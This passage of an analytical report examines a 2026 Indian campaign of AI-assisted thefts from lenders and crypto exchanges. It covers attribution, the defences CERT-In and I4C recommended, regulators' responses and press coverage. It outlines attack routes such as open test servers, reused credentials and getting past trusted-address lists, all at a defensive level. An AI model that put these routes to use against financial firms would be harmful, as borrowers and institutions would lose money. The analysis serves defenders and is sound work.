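The Indian attacks share several features, including the open test environments, the one-rupee payments and the timing during quiet hours, but most of these would make sense for any thief in the same position. The repeat attacks on partly repaired firms are slightly better evidence of a common attacker, because the original intruder would know where to look and might still have a working password.

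AI tools also make it less reliable to identify programmers by their habits, such as how they name files or handle errors. If a language model writes the scripts, many of those patterns come from the model. Two gangs that connect ARTEX to the same model and give it similar instructions may leave almost identical code, while a single gang that changes models halfway through may look like two. The attacker in South Korea used at least three models within a few weeks.

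The inclusion of crypto exchanges is another reason to doubt that one gang was behind all the attacks. Robbing a lender requires knowledge of Indian payment systems and a supply of mule accounts, while emptying a crypto wallet requires a key and some way of laundering coins. One gang could do both, and AI tools make it easier to move from one to the other, but it is equally plausible that different gangs specialise. The reported evidence doesn't show why CERT-In put the wallet thefts and the payment frauds under one name.

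CERT-In may have good unpublished reasons for treating CRAFTY FALCON as one group. Victims must give it logs on demand, and it works with I4C, which tracks stolen money through the banks. Mule accounts that received money from several lenders, or a server that controlled the break-ins at both a lender and an exchange, would connect the cases far more firmly than any shared tool could. CERT-In has not published a link of this kind, so outsiders cannot verify that CRAFTY FALCON is one group.

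The attacker in South Korea could in theory be part of CRAFTY FALCON. The South Korean campaign ran from late September to early October, when thieves were also robbing Indian lenders, and ARTEX appeared in both countries. But the attacker in South Korea stole personal data and looked for buyers, whereas CRAFTY FALCON stole money directly. CrowdStrike did not tie its suspect to any known group, and neither CrowdStrike nor CERT-In has publicly connected the South Korean attacker to CRAFTY FALCON.

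## The recommended defences and what each can stop

CERT-In and I4C recommended measures against nearly every stage of the attacks, from the first break-in to the final payment. These measures appear in the November advisory, the I4C alert, the 20 November advisory and CERT-In's general guide to AI-assisted attacks, published in May.

| Measure | Attack stage it interrupts | Where it falls short |
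|---|---|---|
| Fixing known flaws quickly | Break-in through a newly published flaw | Doesn't affect an intruder who already has a password |
| Separating test and production systems | Move from a test server to the live system | One forgotten shared password undoes it |
| Replacing exposed credentials | Reuse of stolen passwords, tokens and API keys | The company has to find all of them |
| Limiting cloud permissions | Commands sent through the cloud provider's tools | Some accounts still need those powers |
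| Alerts on cloud audit logs | The same commands, and the creation of new accounts | Somebody has to be awake to act on them |
| Extra monitoring on holidays | Thefts timed for quiet hours | Expensive for a small firm |
| Inventory of payment APIs | Use of old or test payment APIs | Doesn't protect the APIs still in use |
| Payment limits and speed checks | Hundreds of rapid transfers | A patient thief can stay below them |
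| Beneficiary checks | Payments to an account in the wrong name | A mule account can pass under its owner's real name |
| Independent checks of records | Payments based on altered records | Too slow for every instant loan |

### Fixing flaws within 12 hours

CERT-In's May guide, *Blueprint for Reducing Exposure and Defending against AI-Assisted Vulnerabilities Exploitation* (2026), came out more than four months before the first payment warning. Its 38 pages cover topics from staff training to backups and include target times for dealing with software flaws.

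| Type of flaw | Target |
|---|---|
| Attackers already exploit it, and it affects internet-facing and especially valuable systems | 12 hours, where feasible |
| Critical, and exposed to the internet | 1 day |
| Attackers already exploit it, but it affects internal systems | 1 day, unless the company has documented other protections |
| Critical, in a high-value internal system | 3 days |
| High severity | 5 days |

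CERT-In calls these times "indicative", and the law firm Khaitan & Co (2026) points out that the blueprint isn't binding, although The Hacker News (2026) described the agency as "requiring" companies to patch within 12 hours where feasible. Khaitan & Co still recommends treating the blueprint as a sign of what regulators are coming to expect. A lender that misses the target commits no offence, but it might have to explain why it did so after a theft.

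A company can also meet the target without installing the update. CERT-In asks companies to "patch, mitigate, or remove exposure", so a lender could disconnect the affected server or restrict who can reach it. Disconnecting a forgotten test server is easy because no customer will notice.

Fast patching matters against attackers who use new flaws as soon as they become public. A lender that normally takes ten days to install an update leaves the flaw open for 240 hours, and cutting that to 12 would reduce the exposure by 95 per cent. But CERT-In found in October that attackers could get from first access to final impact in a few hours, so a thief who broke in soon after the flaw was announced could still finish before the 12-hour deadline. The strictest target also applies only to flaws that attackers are already exploiting, so at least one victim has already been broken into by the time it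 takes effect.

Rushing updates is also risky because an update can stop a payment system from working. In July 2024 a faulty update from CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, most of which had received it automatically. A lender that installs an untested update on its production system could leave thousands of borrowers without their money and not know how to reverse the change.

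Criminals can also disguise malware as an urgent fix. Bharat Threat Feed's *Weekly Brief* (2026) describes attackers who exploited a flaw in a Fortinet program that companies use to manage security software on staff computers. The attackers used the program to send out password-stealing malware that looked like a Fortinet patch. Employees used to installing patches in a hurry may not question a fake one, but a company that had promptly fixed the management program would have closed the route this one took.

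The bigger problem for a small lender is staffing. A week has 168 hours, so keeping one person on duty at all times takes more than four full-time employees, before allowing for holidays and illness. A lender with two technicians can't reliably test and install an update within 12 hours if the announcement comes late on Saturday. Dhanam Online's *AI cyber threat alert*, which covers separate CERT-In advice to patch critical flaws within 24 hours, notes that small businesses often lack advanced security resources.

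Such a lender could prepare a simpler response by deciding in advance which systems anyone on call may disconnect without asking a manager, and writing down how to do it. CERT-In lists temporary measures for flaws that have no patch yet, including isolating the system, restricting access, filtering incoming requests and turning off the affected feature. These measures could also protect a lender for a day or two while it tests an available patch.

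The lender also has to know that it runs the affected software. CERT-In recommends identifying critical and internet-facing systems within the first seven days of its programme, along with adding a second login check for critical access and switching on security logs. Without a list of its systems, a lender might spend most of the 12 hours working out whether the announcement applies to it.

Twelve hours is a reasonable deadline for getting a vulnerable system out of an attacker's reach, but a poor one for installing an update on a live payment system, at least for a small firm that can't quickly undo the update.

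### Separating test systems and replacing credentials

Patching software promptly would not have protected a test server that anyone could reach and that shared a password with production. For such weaknesses, CERT-In's blueprint recommends network segmentation, dividing a network so that an intruder in one part can't easily reach the others. I4C's advice to switch off old, unused and test payment interfaces would remove some of these openings.

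To be properly separated, the test system needs its own passwords, login service and preferably cloud account, as well as a network barrier. Developers should also fill it with invented customer records. An intruder who breaks in would then find a copy of the lender's software but no working credentials for anything valuable. They could still study the copy, so the test system would have some value as a target.

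CERT-In also recommends testing whether the separation works. A tester starts with access to the test system and tries to reach production, much as CRAFTY FALCON did. A lender that tests only once a year could still have a gap for months, because copying one settings file is enough to create one.

Replacing a credential means issuing a new one and disabling the old one, so that a thief's copy stops working. It is among the most effective defences against someone who has only a password or an API key. It does little against an intruder who is still inside the company's systems and can read the new credential wherever it is stored. A company should remove the intruder first, or at least create the new credentials on a machine it knows to be clean. The RBI's October demand for a forensic review after a leak follows the same logic.

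### Why repaired firms were attacked again

CERT-In blamed the repeat attacks on incomplete remediation. It has not published details of any case, but a hypothetical one shows how a sensible repair can fail.

Replacing a stolen bank credential doesn't stop a thief who can still get into the system where it is stored. Suppose a lender finds on a Monday that somebody has used its bank credential to send 40 payments. It installs a new credential from the bank and starts lending again on Tuesday. The thief still has the loan system password they found on a test server and a cloud account they created during the first attack. On Saturday they log in and copy the new bank credential from the settings file.

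Other things an attacker has gained can survive a repair. A small control program may remain on a web server after the company installs the update that would have kept it out. An employee's token may stay valid for weeks after they change their password. A stolen key may still work at a backup site or a payment aggregator after the company has disabled it in its main system. The attacker also keeps whatever they learned about the software.

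That knowledge is probably one reason some second attacks were larger. In the first attack, the thief had to work out how the lender paid its borrowers and test whether the receiving accounts worked, but in the second they could go straight to the transfers.

CERT-In recommends checking that a repair has worked by rescanning the system, trying to break in and reviewing its settings. These checks are good at finding an open server or a missing update, but much worse at finding a stolen password, because a scanner can't detect that a thief has a copy. An account the thief created may also look like any other. The lender has to check who created each account and why, which is hard if the thief has deleted the logs.

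A surer method is to rebuild the affected systems from clean copies and replace every credential they held, even those nobody has seen misused. This could stop lending for days. A small lender that earns its income from new loans has a strong reason to choose a less thorough cleanup, particularly when nobody can show that the intruder is still there.

A repeat attack may come from someone other than the original thief. If a test server stays open, a second criminal with the same tools can find it. The victim would need the same repair in either case.

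### Cloud permissions and alerts

In the November advisory, CERT-In recommended that firms let only approved users and programs run commands through cloud management tools, according to Poireault. It also recommended "least-privilege" roles, which give each account only the powers it needs. For example, a program that sends borrowers text messages does not need to run commands on the payment server. With a least-privilege role, a thief who takes over that program's account can do little beyond sending text messages.

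Two of the other measures limit what an intruder can do from a compromised machine. CERT-In advised protecting the instance metadata service, an internal service that can give cloud computers temporary credentials, so that an intruder can't easily trick a program into handing those credentials over. It also advised restricting rules that let a machine contact any address on the internet. An intruder's program often has to fetch instructions or more software from outside, and it can't do that if the machine may contact only the lender's bank and a few suppliers.

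It is hard to know which permissions each account needs. Small technical teams often grant broad permissions because a narrow set might leave out something that a program uses once a month. Tightening them later can break the program weeks after the change, when the team has forgotten about it. Some administrators must still be able to run commands on every server, so a thief who takes over one of their accounts gets past most of these restrictions.

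Alerts are meant to catch that thief. Poireault reports that CERT-In wanted firms to collect their cloud audit logs in one place, monitor them in real time and raise an alert for high-risk events. These include running a command remotely, changing the code of a program that the cloud provider runs on demand, and creating a new user, role or access key.

An alert for a new access key is especially useful because a small lender may create only a few keys a month. If one is created at 3 a.m. on a Sunday, someone should call the employee whose account created it. Alerts for remote commands and code changes are harder to judge. A company that updates its software 30 times a day will get 30 alerts, and its staff will soon stop reading them unless the alert system can exclude planned updates. An attacker could then try to disguise a malicious change as a planned update.

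The company should also copy the logs to a separate account that its ordinary administrators can't alter, so that a thief who takes over one of those administrators' accounts can't delete the copies.

### Watching at weekends and on holidays

CERT-In recommended round-the-clock monitoring, with more staff and lower alert thresholds during weekends, holidays and other quiet periods.

Suppose a lender makes about 100 payouts an hour on a weekday and sets an alert at 200. On a Sunday night it makes ten an hour, so a thief could add 150 an hour without setting off the alert. An alert set at 30 for that night would go off after about 20 extra payouts. It would also go off if an advertisement brought in a rush of borrowers, and the one person on duty would have to work out whether the payouts were legitimate.

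That person also needs the authority to stop payments. In a theft as fast as the one at VK Venture, an employee who spent the first hour looking for a manager would save less than half of the money. Many small firms pay an outside company to watch their systems because they can't fill the shifts themselves. Such a company can spot a strange login but may not know whether 40 loans on a Sunday night is normal.

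Free Press Journal reports that I4C asked banks' security, transaction monitoring and technology teams to work closely together. One team may see an unusual command on a server while another sees a rise in payouts. Each may consider its own observation too minor to escalate, but the two together would be a strong reason to stop payments.

A lender could also limit how much money its software can draw on. If it expects to lend 3 million rupees over a holiday weekend, it could leave 4 million in the account the software uses and keep the rest in one that needs a manager's approval. The thief could then take at most 4 million. This costs almost nothing, but if borrowers asked for more than 4 million, some would have to wait until Monday.

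### Payment APIs and the people they pay

I4C advised firms to keep a complete list of the APIs they use for payments and to remove any that are old or unused. A useful list records the bank account each API can draw on, the credentials that work with it and the employee responsible for it. To compile the list, a firm should ask its banks and payment aggregators for every credential they have issued to it, as well as asking its own staff, who can't report an API that everyone has forgotten. It should then disable any credentials that nobody can explain.

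Lists of trusted internet addresses need the same attention. IANS and Poireault both report that CRAFTY FALCON got past them by sending requests through outside services the victims already trusted. An address is good evidence of who sent a request only if no stranger can use it. Firms should remove shared services from these lists where they can, and never accept a trusted address in place of a valid credential.

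I4C's advice to verify beneficiaries' names and accounts has a similar weakness. If a thief changes the account number on a genuine borrower's loan but leaves her name, a name check should catch the change because the account belongs to somebody else. But a thief who writes the whole payment instruction can enter the mule's real name, which will match the account. The check works against that thief only if the software also compares the name with an approved loan application.

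A limit on the number of payments can stop more than a limit on their size. As the Mumbai case showed, a size limit has to be high enough to allow ordinary loans.

### A halt after 20 payouts

Suppose a thief steals $2,850 per transfer, close to the average in the Mumbai case. After 700 transfers, the lender has lost $1,995,000. If the lender's payments stop automatically after 20 payouts to new beneficiaries, and resume only when somebody has checked those payouts, it loses at most $57,000, about 3 per cent as much.

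For a lender, though, nearly every borrower is a new beneficiary. A lender that makes 1,000 loans over a ten-hour day would reach the limit of 20 every 12 minutes. If an employee took 15 minutes to check each batch, the day's checks would take twelve and a half hours. The lender would have to hire more people or stop offering instant loans.

The same rule is much more manageable at night. At four loans an hour, the lender would take five hours to reach the limit, and an employee might have to check one or two batches before morning. The borrowers who have to wait may be those with the most urgent needs, such as someone paying a hospital bill on a Sunday night, so the lender would still need a person on call.

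A lender could instead stop payments when they come unusually fast, for example after 20 within ten minutes. This would delay fewer people at night and stop a thief who tried to send hundreds of payments at once. But the VK Venture thieves averaged about six transfers every ten minutes, so they would never have triggered it. A thief who knew the rule could send 19 every ten minutes and finish 700 in a little over six hours.

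The best version counts only payouts that don't match an approved loan. Genuine borrowers would rarely trigger it, so the lender could set the limit at three and lose no more than $8,550. It would fail against a thief who had entered false loans in the lender's own system, so the lender has reason to keep the simpler rule for nights and holidays as well.

A halt in the lender's software can't stop instructions that a thief sends straight to the bank. The bank would have to apply the rule, or at least give the lender a quick way to block its own account. Only someone whose password is not stored on the payment system should be able to raise the limit.

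Whether the delays are worth it depends on how likely a theft is. If the halt wrongly holds up 50 borrowers a week and each delay costs the lender $5 in lost business, the delays cost $13,000 a year. The halt would save about $1.94 million in a theft like this one, so it would pay for itself if the annual risk of such a theft were above about one in 150. The $5 is a guess, but even at several times that cost the halt would look sensible for a lender with an open test server.

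### Checking the records behind a payment

None of these payment controls would reliably catch a thief who had altered the record of whom to pay. In its 20 November advisory, CERT-In told organisations to verify the underlying business records and the authority for a payment, as well as the payment request.

A company can check a change to a supplier's bank account fairly simply. An employee calls the supplier on a number from the original contract and asks whether the change is genuine. The phone number must not come from the database that holds the account number, because an intruder who changed one could have changed the other. The company can also hold payments to the new account for a day and require different people to approve the change and the payment. The list of approvers needs the same protection from tampering.

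A company that handles 40 such changes a week, at five minutes a call, needs less than three and a half hours a week for the calls. A lender that called each of 1,000 borrowers a day would need more than 83 hours of calls daily. It could instead call a random sample, or only those whose account details had changed after they applied. But calls may not catch a borrower invented by a thief, who can also supply a telephone number and an accomplice to answer it, so the lender would have to recheck the identity documents.

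Companies can automate part of the work by keeping a copy of the payee records and comparing it with the live database before each payment run. Any unapproved difference would stop the payment. The copy must be on a system with separate passwords that the intruder can't change.

### Protecting wallet keys

It isn't clear what CERT-In recommended for wallet keys in November. Poireault's account of the advice begins with monitoring and cloud accounts, I4C's measures deal with payments, and the May blueprint doesn't mention cryptocurrency wallets. Exchanges can find more specific standards in the rules of financial regulators outside India.

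The 2023 guidelines from Hong Kong's Securities and Futures Commission required licensed exchanges to keep 98 per cent of customers' coins in cold storage, with limited exceptions. Japan has required at least 95 per cent since 2020, and exchanges there must also hold enough of their own coins offline to replace any customers' coins they keep in hot wallets. If an exchange held $500 million of customers' coins, a thief who copied every hot wallet key could take up to $10 million of them under the Hong Kong rule, or $25 million under the Japanese one. Keeping so few coins in hot wallets slows withdrawals on days when many customers want their coins at once.

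The Hong Kong guidelines also require exchanges to generate keys offline, keep them in a secure environment such as a hardware security module, and make sure that no one person has everything needed to recreate a key. The module is a device that signs transactions without releasing the key, so an intruder who takes over the server connected to it can't copy the key. The intruder may still be able to send the module a fraudulent transfer to sign, which is close to what happened at Binance. To reduce that risk, an exchange can have a separate system check each transfer's size and destination before the module signs it.

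An exchange must also deal with keys it no longer uses. *An Indian Exchange Lost $16 Million From Wallets* (Daodu, 2026) reports that CoinDCX lost $16 million in another theft in October 2026, from wallets it said it had retired. The exchange's chief executive had called earlier reports of a breach a false alarm. No published evidence links the theft to CRAFTY FALCON.

An exchange can retire a wallet in its own software, but the blockchain will still accept transfers signed with the old key. Anyone who has that key can take coins left in the wallet or sent there later by a customer who had saved the address. The exchange should empty the wallet, keep watching it and quickly move any new deposits elsewhere. An outgoing transfer that the exchange didn't make proves that somebody else has the key, and the exchange should immediately replace any other keys stored in the same place.

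An automatic halt would help an exchange only against a thief who sends coins through the exchange's own systems. If the thief has copied a key, the exchange has to rely on keeping little in the wallet or requiring more than one signature.

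## How regulators, companies and the press responded

Most of the official response came from the RBI, which supervises banks, non-bank lenders and payment companies but not crypto exchanges. It acted twice before CERT-In named CRAFTY FALCON and does not seem to have presented any later steps as a response to the November advisory.

| Date (2026) | Step | Whom it covers |
|---|---|---|
| 19 October | RBI advisory on leaked credentials and break-ins | Banks, payment operators, other RBI-regulated firms and their suppliers |
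| Late October | RBI meetings on payment APIs | Banks |
| Late October | CERT-In training | 300 officials from more than 55 financial institutions |
| 5 November | RBI security directions | Non-bank payment system operators |
| Reported 24 November | RBI standards for electronic banking | Bank customers |
| 27 November | RBI rules on suspicious accounts | Payments banks, from July 2027 |

### The RBI's October advisory

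The Economic Times, an Indian business newspaper, said it had reviewed the RBI's advisory of 19 October. EconoTimes, a different outlet, summarised the newspaper's report. The RBI told firms that had a credential leak or a confirmed break-in to treat their systems as compromised until a forensic review cleared them.

A lender that finds one of its passwords in a public code repository will normally change it, look for signs of misuse and carry on if it finds none. Under the RBI's approach, the lender must instead assume the password has been misused until an investigator shows otherwise. CERT-In complained of incomplete remediation 16 days later. A firm that had properly followed the RBI's instruction would have been much less likely to suffer a second theft.

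The approach is also expensive, because forensic investigators are hard to hire when many lenders need them in the same month, and a thorough review can take weeks. EconoTimes does not report whether a lender may keep paying out loans during the review. Allowing payouts would give an intruder who still has access more time to steal, while stopping them could close a small lender for a month because of one developer's carelessness.

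Much of the remaining advice dealt with weaknesses that CRAFTY FALCON used. The RBI told firms to take management interfaces off the public internet, cut back cloud permissions, and search their code, settings, customer apps and cloud storage for exposed credentials. It also told them to shut down test interfaces and test accounts. Lenders therefore had this instruction from their supervisor more than two weeks before CERT-In described test environments as the attacker's usual way in.

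Firms also had to watch for unusual new accounts, bulk data downloads and sudden jumps in automated requests, and to report incidents to both the RBI's central and regional offices. The deadline for these reports is not public.

### Pressure through the banks

Reuters reported on 30 October that the RBI had held a series of meetings with banks. It asked them to look for weaknesses in the APIs that connect them to non-bank lenders and fintech firms, and asked how they were preparing for AI-related risks. The story, which VCCircle carried, relies on three unnamed people, and the RBI did not immediately respond to Reuters.

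One of Reuters' sources said hackers saw smaller lenders, non-bank lenders and their outside suppliers as "softer targets". Working through the banks makes sense because India has roughly 9,000 registered NBFCs, far more than the RBI could inspect closely, and a lender that makes payments by API must connect to a bank, which can refuse it if its security is poor. But a bank that tests its own end of the connection can't see a forgotten test server at the lender's end.

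Another source, a consultant to large banks, said the RBI had already issued the necessary directives and that banks were slow to carry them out. If so, inspections would probably achieve more than new rules.

CERT-In trained 300 officials from 55 institutions in the same week, according to the agency's post on X. That is five or six people per institution on average, which may be enough if they run the payment systems. But the training reached less than 1 per cent of India's non-bank lenders, even if all 55 institutions were lenders of that kind. Reuters does not say which firms took part, or whether any crypto exchange did.

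### The RBI's rules after 4 November

On 5 November, the day after CERT-In named CRAFTY FALCON, the RBI issued cyber security directions for non-bank payment system operators. These operators include payment aggregators, card networks, issuers of prepaid payment wallets, and the National Payments Corporation of India, which runs IMPS.

The RBI had probably been preparing the directions for some time, although their timing makes them look like a reaction. They replace six earlier circulars, the oldest from 2009. Makhana Mornings' *RBI payment-security rules* (2026) traces their main parts to controls on ATM services from December 2019, audit instructions from January 2020 and a cyber-resilience framework from July 2024. Large operators had to follow that framework from April 2025 and medium-sized ones from April 2026. Small operators have until April 2028.

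Payment operators already had to report incidents within six hours when the autumn's thefts took place. The RBI's new guidelines kept that requirement from its earlier rules, according to Business Standard's *RBI tightens cyber oversight of non-bank payment system operators* (2026). Rediff's *How RBI's Six-Hour Reporting Rule Strengthens Digital Payments* (2026), however, presents it as part of the new guidelines and reports that experts welcomed it.

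The directions require an annual audit, with a report to the RBI within two months of the end of the operator's financial year. The auditor must not have provided any other service to the operator in the previous two financial years, so a firm can't hire a company that recently built its defences to audit them. Operators have up to three months to fix what the auditor finds. That is a long time when a thief can break in and transfer funds within a few hours, although a separate rule requires operators to be able to install critical patches immediately when attacks are already known.

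One requirement may slow patching. If an operator uses software whose code it does not own, the developer must certify that the program is "free of vulnerabilities, malwares and any covert channels", and again after every change. No developer can honestly promise this about a large program. An operator that waits for the certificate before installing an urgent fix will also stay exposed for longer.

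The directions do not cover non-bank lenders as such, and they apply only weakly to unregulated suppliers. Operators must ensure that payment gateways and vendors follow the rules "subject to mutual agreement", so a supplier with many other customers could refuse.

Later in November the RBI addressed fraud more generally. It set out stronger standards for electronic banking, including a "stop switch" that lets customers act with one click, without calling the bank, if they think an account is unsafe, Madhyamam reported on 24 November. The reported aim was to give customers more control over their digital payments. A lender that noticed its balance falling could use such a switch too, but it isn't clear that the switch would stop instructions sent through a company's API.

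Three days later the RBI amended its customer-identification rules for payments banks, which take small deposits but can't lend. The banks must follow a uniform procedure, with time limits, for finding and restricting highly suspicious transactions and accounts linked to money mules or cyber fraud, according to webindia123's *RBI issues new norms for payment banks to tackle money mule accounts* (2026).

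Faster action against mule accounts would help however the thieves got in, because stolen rupees have to go to a bank account first. But the rules don't start until July 2027, eight months after the November advisory, and thieves could avoid payments banks unless other banks had to act as quickly.

### Who supervises crypto exchanges

Crypto exchanges in India register with the Financial Intelligence Unit (FIU-IND), a Finance Ministry body that collects reports of suspicious transactions, but no regulator licenses them the way the RBI licenses lenders. They register under anti-money-laundering rules that have covered them since March 2023, so FIU-IND is mainly concerned with who an exchange's customers are and where their money comes from. In June 2024 it fined Binance 188.2 million rupees for breaching those rules.

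In September 2025, two months after thieves took $44 million from CoinDCX, The Economic Times reported that FIU-IND would require exchanges and companies that store coins for others to pass a cyber security audit as part of registration. The auditor would have to be on CERT-In's approved list. CERT-In's general audit guidelines, from July 2025, call for an audit at least once a year.

CERT-In therefore has influence over exchanges even though it does not supervise them. It decides who may audit them, receives their incident reports within six hours and can order a particular exchange to take protective measures. But it lacks the RBI's routine power to inspect a firm and restrict its business.

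An annual audit is a weak defence against the attacks CERT-In described, because a developer can open a test server to the internet the day after an audit ends. The audit rule was a year old when CoinDCX lost $16 million in October 2026 from wallets it said it had retired. An auditor who works from a company's list of active wallets might never check retired ones.

FIU-IND does not appear to have changed its audit rules after the November advisory. The RBI's October instructions went only to firms it regulates and their suppliers, so exchanges were under no comparable order from a supervisor to bring in forensic investigators after a leak.

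### What banks asked of fintech firms

In the days around Diwali, banks also pressed their fintech partners to check new merchants more carefully, tighten the registration of payment recipients, and restrict "straight-through processing" of payouts, in which software pays thousands of accounts without anyone verifying each payment. Business Standard's *Banks push fintechs to plug fraud risks amid surge in digital payments* (2026) reported the requests, based on industry sources and an email from a bank to a fintech partner.

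The email gave two reasons, fraud at "a large payment aggregator" and advisories from the RBI. Business Standard could not identify the aggregator, and does not report that the email mentioned CERT-In or CRAFTY FALCON. The mention of RBI advisories lends some support to The Economic Times' account of the October document, which the RBI has not confirmed. A bank may also find it easier to press a partner by citing their shared regulator.

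Restricting automatic payouts is the most useful of the three requests, because it can stop a thief who already holds a valid API key. It is also the most disruptive, because merchants and borrowers expect their money quickly and the banks were asking for delays in the busiest spending season of the year. India's Unified Payments Interface, which people use to pay from their phones, handled 975 million transactions on 7 November, the day before Diwali, an average of more than 11,000 a second. Business Standard notes that such volumes also make suspicious transfers harder to spot.

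Checking merchants more carefully addresses a different fraud, in which a criminal opens a merchant account to move stolen money through it. It would do little to protect an honest merchant whose key somebody had copied.

Payment firms told the newspaper that they were replacing API keys more often and accepting instructions only from approved internet addresses. The address restriction still stops less capable thieves, but CERT-In had reported a week earlier that CRAFTY FALCON could get past it.

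One interviewee told Business Standard that regulated companies like theirs came under attack every day and had built systems to detect intruders, while many "old school systems" still had to catch up. A regulated company would be expected to say this, and the aggregator in the bank's email may well have been regulated too.

### The exchanges' silence

The crypto news site Cointelegraph asked five Indian exchanges, CoinDCX, CoinSwitch, WazirX, ZebPay and Mudrex, for comment on the advisory. There appears to be no public reply from any of them, and no separate public statement about CRAFTY FALCON.

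An exchange's public silence is weak evidence of whether it lost coins. It would fear a rush of withdrawals if it had, and would gain little from being named in a story about theft if it hadn't. Exchanges must report attacks to CERT-In, but that duty does not require them to tell the public.

Many of the financial firms whose troubles became public that autumn are listed on the stock market, including State Bank of India, AU Small Finance Bank, Spandana Sphoorty and Niyogin Fintech. Listed companies have to disclose serious frauds to investors. The five exchanges are, as far as is known, privately owned. The public list of victims therefore probably over-represents listed companies, and the absence of exchanges from it is weaker evidence than it seems that none were harmed.

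A large crypto theft is difficult to hide because anyone can see the transfers. In July 2025 the blockchain investigator ZachXBT publicized the CoinDCX theft before the company announced it. If CRAFTY FALCON had emptied a major exchange's best-known wallets, somebody would probably have noticed. Smaller losses, or losses at a little-known company that stores coins for others, could more easily have gone unnoticed.

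CERT-In, I4C and the IT ministry did not immediately respond to questions about the November advisory, according to *China-linked tools used in AI-driven cyberattacks on Indian financial firms* (2026), a Reuters story in Business Standard.

### Expert comment

There are few independent assessments of the November advisory. Neither IANS nor Reuters quoted an outside expert on whether CERT-In's evidence was good or its advice practical, and there seems to be no detailed published criticism. The most pointed expert remark of the period, the consultant's complaint about slow implementation, came before the advisory and was about banks.

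Cointelegraph's coverage quoted earlier statements by two outside commentators, neither of whom was reacting to CERT-In's warning. Michael Coates, a security executive, had called for defenders to have the best AI models. Ari Redbord, head of policy at the blockchain tracing company TRM Labs, had spoken about security audits.

Coates's proposal has some merit here. A lender could have an AI agent search its own systems as often as every night for open test servers and copied passwords, and find them before a thief did. That would suit a small firm that can't afford a team of testers, and it would catch a server opened the day after an audit.

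Little evidence suggests that the attacker succeeded against the Indian victims because it had a better model. The weaknesses CERT-In described in October were conventional, and the attacker in South Korea relied mainly on a model that was far from the strongest available. An ordinary model would probably have found most of the same weaknesses for the defenders, but at a lender with two technicians, fixing them would have taken longer than finding them. The best models would matter more against an attacker who was discovering new flaws, which CERT-In has not accused CRAFTY FALCON of doing.

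### How the press framed the advisory

Cointelegraph led with the crypto exchanges, which were among the targets and where its readers keep money. Most of what CERT-In described concerned payments in rupees, but anyone who read only the opening would think the campaign was mainly about stealing cryptocurrency.

Indian outlets tended to do the reverse. IANS opened with banks, NBFCs and fintech firms, and did not mention crypto exchanges, the names of the AI tools or China. Deccan Chronicle put banks and fintech firms in its headline but listed the exchanges directly below it. Hindustan Times drew attention to the mule accounts. On 21 November, Mathrubhumi reported that cyber robbers were targeting the country's banks, although banks were not on the reported target list.

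IANS named State Bank of India, AU Small Finance Bank and Spandana Sphoorty at the end of its story, which could also lead readers to count all three as victims of the same campaign. Reuters made this less likely by giving details of each case. State Bank of India had found 3,897 customer records on the dark web, and AU was investigating a possible leak of customer data. Only Spandana, which reported unauthorised debits from a bank account, described the kind of loss CERT-In was warning about. Reuters added that CERT-In had not said which incidents were connected with CRAFTY FALCON.

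Poireault, writing for the British trade publication Infosecurity Magazine, opened by saying that researchers had previously attributed some of the tools to Chinese hacking groups. He gave far more technical detail than the news agencies and pointed out that anyone could use the tools. He described the attack up to the transfers, but not what happened to the money in the mule accounts, where a bank might still have frozen it.

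Reuters also emphasised China. It reported that security researchers had linked at least two of the tools to the country, but that CERT-In had not called the attacks state-sponsored. It cited CrowdStrike's finding that a China-linked group had used ARTEX to spy on more than 200 organisations in at least 14 countries. The story did not mention the exposed test environments, which lenders could have checked for the same day.

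As other outlets repeated the claim that some of the tools were linked to China, it became less clear who had made the link. Business Standard's summary above the Reuters text attributed it to security researchers. The headline of CNA's *India flags Chinese-linked AI tools in hacking campaign against financial firms* (2026) could be read as attributing it to India. By 21 November, *India's cyber agency flags payment fraud across financial services* (Bishnu J, 2026) said that CERT-In had named several tools "including at least two linked to China", without mentioning the researchers. The wording is accurate, but a reader would naturally assume that the Indian government had made the link.

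The Hacker News similarly attributed the altered-record thefts to AI in the headline of its article on the 20 November advisory, *AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Trigger Unauthorized Payments at Indian Banks and Fintech Firms* (2026), but later in the article it separated those thefts from CERT-In's findings about AI tools.
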